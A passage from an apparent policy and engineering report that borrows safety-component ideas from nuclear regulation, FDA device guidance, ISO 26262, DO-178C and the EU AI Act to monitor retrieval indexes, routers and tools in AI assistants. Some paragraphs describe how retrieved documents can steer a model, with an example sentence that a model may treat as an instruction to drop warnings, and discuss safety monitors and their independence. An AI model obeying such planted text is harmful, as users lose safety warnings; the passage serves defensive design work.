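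This gives section 50.69 an advantage over the maintenance rule. Both add duties for unlabelled equipment, but section 50.69 also removes duties where a label exaggerates a part's importance. However, it depends more on the risk assessment. If the assessment leaves out a connection such as the network at Browns Ferry, operators may put the equipment in RISC-4 and give it less attention.

The licence renewal rule, 10 CFR 54.4, applies when an owner wants to run a plant beyond its original licence. Paragraph (a)(2) covers equipment that isn't safety-related if its failure could prevent a safety function. This is nearly the same as the maintenance rule's prevention test, but the renewal rule has no equivalent of the shutdown test. The renewal review mainly covers ageing in long-lived parts without moving components, such as pipes and supports, and leaves pumps and similar machinery to programmes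 like the maintenance rule. A heating pipe above a safety-related panel could therefore come under both rules, while a turbine that can cause a scram would come under the maintenance rule but not necessarily the renewal review.

### Whether the rule worked

The best evidence available here is about compliance. By February 1997, NRC staff had completed 18 inspections and concluded that most operators had implemented the rule adequately. Some operators had not worked on it seriously until the last of the five preparatory years, and their programmes were weak.

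The original rule only encouraged operators to assess the risk before taking equipment out of service. By July 1998, inspectors had visited every American nuclear plant. All the operators had developed a way to assess the risk, but inspectors found cases in which operators had skipped the assessment, including some where the maintenance significantly increased the risk. Partly because of this, the NRC made the assessment compulsory in 1999.

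These findings show that inspections can uncover gaps in a monitoring programme, but not that the rule made plants safer. They also come from the agency that wrote the rule. The industry says it had been putting more effort into maintenance since 1982, so a fall in scrams after 1996 could have had other causes. A more convincing study would compare scrams that began in newly covered equipment with those that began elsewhere, before and after the rule took effect.

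The burden is also hard to measure, though the NRC tried to limit it. In 1993, before the rule took effect, it replaced the yearly review with one per refuelling cycle. It encourages operators to use tests they already perform, and the guideline advises against monitoring that needs elaborate models or excessive data. Callan expected plants with effective maintenance to face less work, since they could keep most equipment under (a)(2). But the flexibility made inspection harder. Similar plants covered different equipment and set different limits, so inspectors had to understand each programme separately.

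The rule's requirements may also have changed since the NRC's 2018 draft. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months. Anyone who wants to copy the maintenance rule should check the current text, but a later change would not alter what plants learned from the older version.

### What AI companies could borrow

The three tests translate fairly well to AI systems. A directory of crisis lines would meet the emergency-use test, because the assistant relies on it when a user is in danger. A retrieval index would meet the prevention test if its failure could stop the assistant from giving a needed warning. The closest match to the shutdown test is a search tool that starts returning whole documents, which triggers a safety classifier that moves the user to a weaker model. The company could monitor each of these parts without reclassifying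 it as safety equipment, which would bring all the stricter requirements.

The distinction between running and standby equipment is also useful for AI systems, because a fallback model or a filter for rare dangerous requests is standby equipment and needs its own performance criteria and regular probes. Limits on failures should also account for how often the system uses each part.

AI companies should be more cautious than nuclear plants about ignoring failures that have never happened. Nuclear plants have decades of records, and much of their equipment stays the same for years. AI products are new, and an engineer who looked only at past failures would have had little warning of the code that restored Grok's old instructions or the bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's reasoning.

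But AI companies can create many of these failures safely. An engineer can empty an index or disable a router in a test system, whereas a nuclear operator cannot make a reactor unstable to see what happens. Browns Ferry's staff did deliberately overload the pump controllers, but only after the scram. A sensible rule for AI systems would cover any part whose failure had caused harm in the company's own product, in a similar product or in a fault-injection test. This would not catch everything, because engineers would still have to choose which faults to inject.

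NUMARC 93-01 lets new plants deal with a lack of history by putting equipment under (a)(1) from the start and monitoring it against goals until it has an acceptable record. An AI company could do the same after every significant change, and it could build the record much faster. It can run 300 probes in an hour, while a generator tested once a month would take 25 years to complete 300 starts. If 300 independent probes all pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, since a part that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

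Such a record is valid only while the system stays the same. A diesel generator is much the same machine after a year, but an AI company may change its prompt, index, router and model within a month, and any of these changes could make the old results misleading. The 300 probes also provide little evidence about how the system handles requests unlike them.

The guideline also allows a new nuclear plant to rely partly on an older plant's record, but only if the two designs are similar enough, the older plant's maintenance works well and the plants share their experience. Such comparisons are risky for AI, because two products can use the same model and behave differently in different harnesses. Few competing AI companies would meet the condition on sharing experience, as they mostly choose which incidents to publish and how much to explain.

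The hardest part of the rule for AI companies to copy may be its clear signal of failure. Everyone in the control room knows when a reactor has scrammed, and plants report scrams to the NRC. When an assistant leaves out a warning, the user may never find out, and the answer looks ordinary in the company's records. The NRC could start with the shutdowns that worried it in the 1980s and work back to the equipment that caused them, whereas an AI company has to define the harmful outcome and find a way to detect it before it can count how often it happens.

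## Cars, aircraft and medical devices: proving that functions are separate

Nuclear plants monitor ordinary equipment if its failure could disturb a safety system. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices often try to show that the failure of a less important part can't disturb a safety system. If they succeed, they can build that part to ordinary standards. Otherwise they have to hold it to the stricter standard or control its effects. An AI company could avoid a lot of monitoring this way.

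### The FDA's test for medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Some also contain ordinary software, such as a program that stores records. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, but let the FDA assess how such software affects a device function in the same product. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), explains how the agency does this and applies the same approach to hardware.

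The FDA's guidance defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". A program that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions. The "device function-under-review" is the one the FDA is examining before sale. An "other function" may not be a medical device, or it may be a device that is exempt from this review or for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

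One part can have several functions because the definition is based on purpose. Someone who assessed the pharmacy's retrieval index as a whole could easily overlook its role in the bleeding warning.

The maker first asks whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review. A connection between them does not by itself mean that there is an effect. The FDA suggests questions such as these:

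- Does the other function supply data for a critical calculation, or results that the reviewed function relies on?
- Do the two functions share code, or can the other function write to memory that holds the reviewed function's code or data?
- Can the other function slow the reviewed one down or use memory that it needs?
- Do they share a screen?
- Does the reviewed function need special privileges to prevent the other one from delaying or interrupting it?

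If there is an effect, the maker asks whether it could increase risk or worsen performance, including by creating a new cause of harm, making an existing harm more severe, or weakening a measure that controls a risk. If the effect is helpful, the maker must also confirm that the reviewed function would not get worse if the other function failed. The pharmacy's index would fail this test because the bleeding warning depends on it.

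The FDA recommends separating the functions as far as possible, for example by keeping their code and data apart. Where they can't be separated, the maker should explain the connections in its hazard analysis and add controls.

### A brain-injury test and a cosmetic device

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a product that diagnoses traumatic brain injury soon after an accident. It records electrical signals from the patient's brain and combines them with answers to an electronic questionnaire. The functions under review are recording the signals, making the diagnosis and presenting the result. The FDA treats the questionnaire and the general-purpose computer as other functions.

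The questionnaire affects the diagnosis, and the effect could be harmful because wrong answers could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The maker has to show that it limits inaccurate answers and that its algorithm can detect them. The maker also has to show that an ordinary computer has enough processing power and a large enough screen. The FDA evaluates how the questionnaire affects the diagnosis, but not the questionnaire itself.

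Suppose an update to the questionnaire records every skipped question as "no". The brain signals would be as accurate as before, but a patient who skipped the question about losing consciousness could be sent home with a serious injury.

Another example is a cosmetic device that delivers energy to the body and has an optional phone app. The app sends treatment records to online storage, but cannot do so while the device is delivering energy. The FDA therefore accepts that the app has no effect on the treatment, and the maker need not include documents about the app in its application. The maker still has to record its reasoning, which inspectors can ask to see.

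If the maker changes one of the other functions, it must assess whether the change could significantly affect the reviewed function, and it may need to apply again. It must also report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, even if it is unsure which function was responsible. The same reporting rule would be sensible for AI incidents, because companies can take weeks to trace a fault.

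The guidance is less helpful when a part gets worse without anyone changing it. The pharmacy's leaflets go out of date even if nobody touches the index, and an assessment that starts with a planned modification would miss this. The chain would still need to monitor the age of its leaflets.

### Freedom from interference in cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each safety requirement one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D (strictest). Parts without such requirements need only ordinary quality management. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the ninth part of the standard, includes the criteria for letting parts with different levels coexist.

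If a car's radio and brake warning run on the same processor, the maker can either develop the radio software to the same safety level as the brake warning, which is expensive, or show that the radio cannot interfere with the warning. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, calls the first approach "Maximum ASIL Design" and the second "Mixed ASIL Design".

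TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from a company that makes software tools for cars, explains that under the standard, one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. This applies in one direction at a time, so the brake warning may be allowed to interrupt the radio even though the radio must never block the warning. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that two parts at the same level can also interfere with each other, and a part at a higher level can disturb one at a lower level.

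The standard covers interference through memory, timing and execution, and exchanged information. One program might overwrite another's data, take processing time the other needs, or send it a late or corrupted message. Engineers can block access to protected memory, stop programs that run too long, and add a sequence number and checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect a missing or damaged one. A guide from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership on vehicle software, describes memory partitioning and timing monitoring in detail.

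The evidence that these protections are enough comes from a dependent failure analysis. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes this as a search for single events or causes that could defeat the separation and violate a safety requirement. According to Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities*, engineers have to examine every sub-part of the design, which takes a lot of work.

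The analysis also covers common causes. If the radio and the brake warning share a power supply, one electrical fault can disable both without either interfering with the other. Similarly, a pharmacy might keep two separate indexes but convert the documents for both with the same faulty program.

### Partitions in aircraft software

Older aircraft usually had a separate computer for each function. These computers exchanged little besides sensor readings and control data, so a fault in one rarely spread to the others. Newer aircraft often run several functions on one computer and contain faults with partitioning, a combination of hardware and software barriers.

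DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. According to *Partitioning* (Charrier, 2015), partitions are useful because they let software of different levels share a system and because they limit how much an update to one program affects the others. Both benefits save money, partly because the maker has less to recertify after a change.

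Memory barriers prevent a program from changing data in another partition. Timing barriers usually give each partition fixed slots on the processor, so a program that gets stuck uses only its own time. Messages between partitions go through defined channels, and the receiving program still has to handle missing or invalid data.

An example from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, shows how a timing barrier can fail. A program starts a large memory transfer near the end of its slot. The processor moves on to the next partition, but the transfer continues in separate hardware and can slow that partition's access to memory. An engineer who checked only the times at which each program ran would miss this interference.

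The maker therefore has to analyse the shared hardware as well as the programs, calculate the longest time each critical task could take, and test whether a faulty program can get past the partitions. The software that enforces the partitions has to meet the safety level required of the most critical program it protects. Commercial operating systems can be hard to approve for this role because many are complex and of unknown integrity, according to a study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

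The proof also depends on several companies. An FAA handbook on shared aircraft computers sets out the commitments the organisations involved must make to one another. The maker of an application, for example, needs to know how much processing time the computer guarantees. An AI company that buys its search tool from one supplier and its model from another would need similar commitments, including notice before either supplier changes its product.

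### Separate programs, shared input

The same kinds of interference can occur in the pharmacy's assistant:

| Kind of interference | In a car or aircraft | In the pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A program overwrites another's data | The indexing program overwrites the table of maximum doses |
| Timing and execution | A program takes processing time that another needs | A slow search leaves no time for the safety filter, and the harness skips it |
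| Exchanged data | A message arrives late or damaged | A leaflet arrives without its last page |

Ordinary engineering can deal with all of these. The chain could store the dose table where the indexing program can't write, reserve time for the filter and verify that each leaflet is complete.

But a complete leaflet that arrives on time can still change how the model behaves. The harness puts retrieved documents, tool results and the chain's safety instructions into one input, and any of this text can affect any part of the answer. Running the index and the model on separate computers does not prevent this. In An and colleagues' experiment, even harmless documents made most models less safe.

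Nothing had broken in that experiment, so a search for failures that spread from one part to another would have had no initial failure to trace. Vehicle engineers treat this kind of problem separately, under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

The problem is easier to detect with the FDA's questions. Retrieval supplies data that the answer relies on, and it also adds text to the prompt that contains the assistant's instructions. If a document contains the sentence "Customers prefer short answers without warnings", the model may treat it as an instruction. A checksum would miss this because it only confirms that the sentence arrived intact.

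The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes a related difficulty. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks to be independent, so they can test each one alone. In machine learning, training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against others. The passage is about training data, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. A line added to make answers shorter could also remove warnings from them.

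If the chain applied the coexistence rule strictly, it would have to hold every source of text to the same standard as the safety instructions. It might manage this for a few hundred leaflets that its own pharmacists check, but it couldn't for web search, because nobody can certify the whole web. The chain could still turn off web search for medical questions.

It could also restrict what each tool can add to the input. A stock tool that can return only "available" or "unavailable" has far less influence than one that returns a supplier's product description. Tests can measure how much interference remains after these restrictions for a chosen set of questions. But proving separation would require showing that no leaflet or tool result would ever change a safety-relevant answer, and tests cannot show that.

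### Moving a check outside the model

The best reply to this objection is that the model does not have to perform every safety-relevant function. For example, a fixed program can enforce a dose limit, because the calculation does not require understanding language.

Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 12 kg, and the chain allows at most 10 mg per kilogram in a single dose. The model proposes 200 mg. The program calculates a limit of 120 mg, blocks the answer and tells the parent to ask a pharmacist. The retrieved documents cannot change this calculation.

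However, the check needs reliable inputs. If it takes the weight from the model, and the model writes 21 kg instead of 12, the limit becomes 210 mg and the dose passes. The program should take the weight from a form the parent fills in. It should also write the sentence that states the dose, because a model writing freely could add "give him another spoonful if he's still hot", which contains no amount in milligrams to check.

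The chain could also move the bleeding warning outside the model. A program would compare the customer's prescriptions with a table of dangerous combinations and add a fixed warning about ibuprofen and warfarin. The warning would then depend on the table and the prescription database instead of the retrieval index. If the database returned an empty list by mistake, the customer would get no warning. The chain would therefore have to monitor the table and the database more strictly, but checking a table is easier than checking the effect of every possible document.

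Other functions are harder to move. A fixed word list would miss many messages from people thinking about suicide and would flag people discussing a film. A separate classifier that reads only the user's message would be safe from misleading documents, but it could not detect a danger in a file or tool result. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 read that material too, so it can affect their results. A company often has to choose between protecting a check from outside text and giving it enough information to work.

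### How TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat separation

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels according to how they affect a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system while it runs |
| B | Used only to develop that system |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and control |

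TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I under existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods, but they can't develop Class III either way. At levels A to C, TR 5469 gives no known way to reduce the risk of Class III enough, but at level D it allows existing methods for all three classes. A large language model that gives warnings itself would probably belong in Class III, so a company has a strong reason to move the warnings out of the model.

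The dose check would not automatically put the model at level D. TR 5469 places AI with an indirect effect on safety at level C, and its example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the check misses one excessive dose in 1,000 because of unusual product names. If the model proposes 10 excessive doses a day, one gets through about every 100 days. If a fault in the index raises the number to 500 a day, one gets through every two days, even though the check is as reliable as before. The chain should therefore count how often the check blocks an answer, since a sudden rise would reveal a problem elsewhere.

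TR 5469 describes three designs for safer systems. One switches to a simple non-AI back-up when a monitor detects a problem. Another keeps the AI's output within fixed limits, sometimes called a safety cage. The third combines several AI components, for example by having them vote. The fixed limits can be so strict that the AI adds nothing. For example, if the pharmacy's program accepted only the exact wording of the leaflet, the chain could simply show the leaflet instead. If the monitor also uses AI, engineers have to justify its independence from the main system, which would be difficult if both used the same language model.

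*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that combines several of these measures. The AI predicts how hydrogen would spread during refuelling, and people in the control room can override its output. The designers kept the AI's monitor independent of the safety function, so that a fault in the monitor would not make the system less safe. A pharmacy customer asking about a medicine is less able to override a wrong answer, because she usually doesn't know the right one.

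For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It helps each maker build its own argument, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough, rather than setting detailed requirements for every system, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It also covers the period after sale, including data from vehicles on the road and new approval after retraining, so a maker cannot rely only on a proof from the design stage.

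Ordinary software around the AI still has to meet ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, gives the example of a conventional program that prepares data for the model. Engineers assess the model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the program under ISO 26262, even though both belong to the same AI system. An AI company could likewise assess the harness and the formatter by ordinary software standards, which are much better developed than those for models. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that could directly or indirectly affect the vehicle's safety. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be an outside supplier's AI search tool.

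*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that would detect failures in a vehicle's AI and trigger a safe state. It argues that the whole system can then meet its safety goals even if the AI fails without reporting an error. Whether the system meets them depends on what share of dangerous failures the monitor detects, and engineers can build such a monitor only for behaviour they can specify precisely. A rule like "No single dose above 10 mg per kilogram" is precise enough, but "Warn the customer about anything in her history that makes this medicine risky" is not, so the pharmacy would still depend on the model and the text it receives for those warnings.

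## The EU AI Act's definition of a safety component

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly regulates an AI system as a whole rather than its individual parts. If a system is high-risk, the company behind it must keep logs, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. These duties cover the system's tools, indexes and routers, even if nobody considers them safety equipment. The Act's definition of a safety component matters mainly because it helps determine which systems are high-risk.

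### The definition and its 2026 amendment

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function (the purpose test) or if it is something "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of persons or property (the consequence test).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It kept the old wording but added that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company can therefore influence whether a part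 has a safety function by how it describes the part, but not whether the part's failure would hurt someone.

The European Parliament and Council explained that the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. They also added paragraphs to Article 6, which sets the classification rules. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, efficiency or convenience. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* treats the change as a narrowing, but only the purpose test is clearly narrower.

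The amendment may have accidentally narrowed the consequence test for property, because Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property. Suppose an AI program that saves energy could burn out a factory's equipment while the building is empty. The program meets the definition in Article 3(14), but its maker could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that Article 6(1b) doesn't bring it back in. A regulator could reply that a program that can start a fire isn't "non-safety related".

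### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, two months before the amendment. The draft quotes the old definition but already explains a safety function in nearly the same words as the new one. The Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

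One of the draft's examples is an AI program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The program is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide, even though saving fuel isn't a safety function. A program that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

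For the consequence test, the draft counts wrong outputs, delays and gradual drift as failures, as well as a complete loss of service. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and financial loss or a slightly worse service doesn't count. A regulator would judge a part's purpose from manuals and advertisements, and its possible consequences from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail.

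The draft also counts supervising a safety component as a safety function. A company that adds an AI monitor to such a component may therefore have added another safety component.

### The narrower account for critical infrastructure

Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes safety components more narrowly for infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. They are systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to work. The recital's examples are fire alarm controls in data centres and water pressure monitoring. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

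Under this account, a part can fail to count as a safety component because the infrastructure can't run without it, even though it may be the most dangerous part to lose. Reactor coolant, the IAEA's example of something important to safety, would be excluded because a plant needs it every day to make electricity.

Article 3(14) has no such condition. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a lawyer could argue that the consequence test applies in full to a power grid. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, indicates that the Commission prefers the narrow reading, under which a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and systems that only inform or optimise are excluded. For ordinary products, however, the Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can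 be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

### How a system becomes high-risk, and from when

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, or that is itself such a product. In both cases, the law must require an outside body to assess the product. The rule on use covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring systems, emergency patient triage systems and safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task.

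The label "safety component" therefore affects only regulated products and critical infrastructure. Part of an ordinary chatbot can meet the definition, but meeting it creates no duties.

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Article 6(1a) applies to the whole Act, so it should affect critical infrastructure from December 2027. Digital Policy Alert gives the 2028 date for the new paragraphs of Article 6, but this seems right only for products. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. Since these articles apply only to high-risk systems, they will probably have little effect before the classification rules apply.

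A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This exemption suits lifts better than AI assistants, which change far more often. Replacing an assistant's model looks like a significant change, but companies and regulators could easily disagree about whether replacing its retrieval index is one.

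Separate safety laws cover cars and aircraft, and those laws are to incorporate the Act's requirements over time. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

### Duties that reach unlabelled parts

Once a system is high-risk, five of the Act's duties affect auxiliary components:

| Article | What the provider must do | Possible use for an auxiliary component |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Build the system to record events that help to identify risks | Record which documents the index returned |
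| 15, robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to faults, including those from other systems | Give a safe answer when a tool returns nothing |
| 25(4), suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and access it needs from suppliers | Require notice before a supplier changes a search tool |
| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Send daily probes through the router |
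| 73, incidents | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Use traces to link an injury to a stale result |

The examples are interpretations, since the Act doesn't mention routers or retrieval. Only Article 25(4) explicitly names tools and components. It exempts suppliers that offer them to the public under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council also added breaches of this article to those punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. An AI company that buys its search tool from a supplier therefore has a legal reason to ask for the kind of commitments that aircraft suppliers already make to each other.

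Monitoring under Article 72 must include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems "where relevant". For example, one AI system might translate a patient's words and another might judge how urgent the case is. If the first translates "crushing pain" as "discomfort", testing the second alone would not reveal the error. This analysis has to cover only interactions with other AI systems, unlike the audits that Neumann and Singh propose. A fault in an ordinary database would come under the general duty to monitor performance. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

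Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current definition. The word "indirectly" matters for auxiliary components because their faults usually reach people through the model's answer. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A company that can't detect missing warnings may never become aware of the harm they cause, so incident reporting depends on good monitoring.

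### A retrieval index in a triage assistant

Suppose an AI assistant questions patients as they arrive at a hospital's emergency department. It retrieves the protocol for their symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. Then its search index begins to return an old protocol for chest pain, and the assistant tells a man having a heart attack to wait.

The assistant is high-risk because Annex III, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes emergency patient triage. This classification does not depend on whether the index is a safety component. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* concludes from the Commission's draft that splitting a system into modules does not avoid classification, so treating the index as a separate system would not help the company.

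All five duties apply to the assistant, including the index, though Article 25(4) matters only if an outside supplier provides part of the assistant. The company should record which version of the protocol the assistant used, because the general duty in Article 12 covers events that help to identify a risk, and using an outdated protocol is plainly such an event. The opposing argument seems weaker. Article 12 lists exact log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, where the log must show which reference database the system searched, so the company's lawyers could argue that the Act would contain a similar list for triage if it required one.

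Responsibility for the documents is less clear. If the hospital uploads its own protocols, it controls some of the documents the assistant retrieves. The Act defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce an output, which seems to cover retrieved documents. Organisations that use a high-risk system must ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose, so the hospital probably shares responsibility for an outdated protocol. The company would still have to design the system to handle outdated protocols.

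The assistant may also be a medical device, which would make it high-risk under the product rule if device law requires an outside assessment. Lawyers could then disagree about whether the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, and preparing for the earlier date would be safer. The European Parliament and Council also let the Commission limit duties such as logging where a product law gives at least equal protection. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves reports of deaths and injuries to device law.

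The word "emergency" could cause the biggest dispute. An app that tells people at home whether to see a pharmacist, a doctor or an ambulance crew does some of the work of emergency triage. If a court decided that this was not emergency triage, and the app was not a medical device that needed an outside assessment, none of the five duties would apply, even though the same outdated protocol could still kill someone.

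### A router in a general chatbot

Suppose a company's chatbot uses a router to send messages from people in distress to a more careful model, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in 2025. Then the router stops switching models, and the default model answers those messages too.

The router fits the definition in Article 3(14) very well because it is a component of an AI system and the company built it to reduce a risk to health. But the chatbot is not a product under Annex I and doesn't run critical infrastructure, so calling the router a safety component has no effect.

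The duties could still apply if the chatbot is high-risk for another reason. The Commission's draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements suggest the opposite. On this reading, a chatbot advertised as helping with every decision at work, including hiring, could be high-risk, and all five duties would cover its router.

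Companies have a serious argument that silence about a use does not amount to intending it. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it treats foreseeable misuse separately. If silence counted as intent, nearly every general chatbot would be high-risk, which would fit poorly with a law that lists high-risk uses one by one. But a company that advertises its chatbot for sorting job applicants would struggle to deny that it intended this use. The outcome would depend on its marketing as a whole, and the router would not affect it.

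If the same company makes a high-risk chatbot and the model it runs on, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the chatbot and receives its incident reports. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

If the chatbot is not high-risk, its maker may still have duties for the underlying model. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show they do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. They commit to monitoring their models after release, giving outside evaluators access and reporting serious incidents within deadlines like those in Article 73. They must also update their safety assessment if a model gains new tools or its use in other systems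 changes materially, so the assessment covers part of the harness.

The code names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It therefore fits the routers that OpenAI and Anthropic use against hacking and biological misuse better than a router for people in distress. If Anthropic's router stopped switching dangerous biology requests, the company would have good reason to revisit its assessment. If the distress router failed, the clearest commitment that would apply is the incident report, which would come only after someone had been seriously harmed. The code also has limited legal force. The European Parliament and Council note that following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

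### A weather tool in a grid-control aid

A grid operator uses an AI aid that helps staff balance supply and demand. One winter evening, the weather tool that the aid calls returns the previous day's forecast. The aid predicts strong wind, so staff don't start a reserve power station, and part of a city loses power.

Whether the duties apply depends on what the aid is for. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, an AI system that detects anomalies to monitor load distribution or grid stability is high-risk, but one that forecasts demand is not, provided that separate systems handle the core safety functions. If this aid warns of overloads, all five duties would probably cover it, including the weather tool, but none would apply if it only helps staff buy electricity cheaply.

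Many aids do both. The operator could argue that staff and automatic circuit breakers protect the grid, and that the aid only informs the staff. A regulator could answer that staff rely on the aid when they decide whether to start a reserve station, so a wrong forecast defeats that protection. The consequence test in Article 3(14) supports the regulator, while recital 55 supports the operator, because a forecast does not directly protect the grid. The operator would have the better case under the Commission's draft, but a court that put more weight on the article could decide differently.

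Under the draft, a national government must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers about the designation and can instead demand compliance in the purchase contract. A software company could therefore sell the same aid to two grid operators and have high-risk duties for only one.

If the aid is high-risk, its provider needs a written agreement with the company that runs the weather tool, whether or not the tool uses AI. A free forecast from a public weather service could cause a dispute, because the exemption from this requirement depends on a free and open-source licence, and being free of charge isn't enough. The provider could rely less on the agreement by having the aid check each forecast's date and reject old ones.

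Article 73's two-day reporting deadline applies to a "serious and irreversible" disruption. If engineers restored power three hours after a blackout began, the operator could call the disruption reversible. But if a patient on a home ventilator died during the blackout, the death would itself be a serious incident, and the provider would have 10 days to report it.

### Whether the definition is too broad or too narrow

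Critics can object that the consequence test has no clear limit. It may also penalise the companies that look hardest for faults. If an engineer records an unlikely way a thermostat could leave an elderly person in a freezing room, that record could become evidence that the thermostat is a safety component. A competitor that never looked would have no such record. Uncertainty about the definition's scope was part of the reason for the Omnibus, and companies need to know in advance which rules apply to them.

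The consequence test, which covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, brings in fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical danger. In addition, a product's AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, which excludes most household devices even if their components meet the definition.

A definition based on purpose alone would leave worse gaps. It would exclude the gas appliance because its maker wanted to save fuel. It would also exclude the network at Browns Ferry, if that were an AI system, because its purpose was to connect pump controllers. Companies could also describe a safety feature as user assistance, and some would do so honestly, as the pharmacy chain might with its retrieval index.

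Keeping both tests was the right choice, but the three examples suggest that most of the gaps lie outside the definition. The index comes under the Act because of how the assistant is used, and the distress router can fall outside the Act despite meeting the definition. Extending the duties to general chatbots whose safeguards depend on such routers would close more of the gaps than another change to Article 3(14). It would also cost companies more, and lawmakers would have to decide which safeguards count.

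## A monitoring programme worked through for a medication assistant

The EU AI Act can require a company to monitor an AI system, but it leaves the method to the company, and there is no established method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants were often unsure what to monitor, what to treat as normal, and what to do when a number looked wrong. The report lists these problems but does not prescribe methods.

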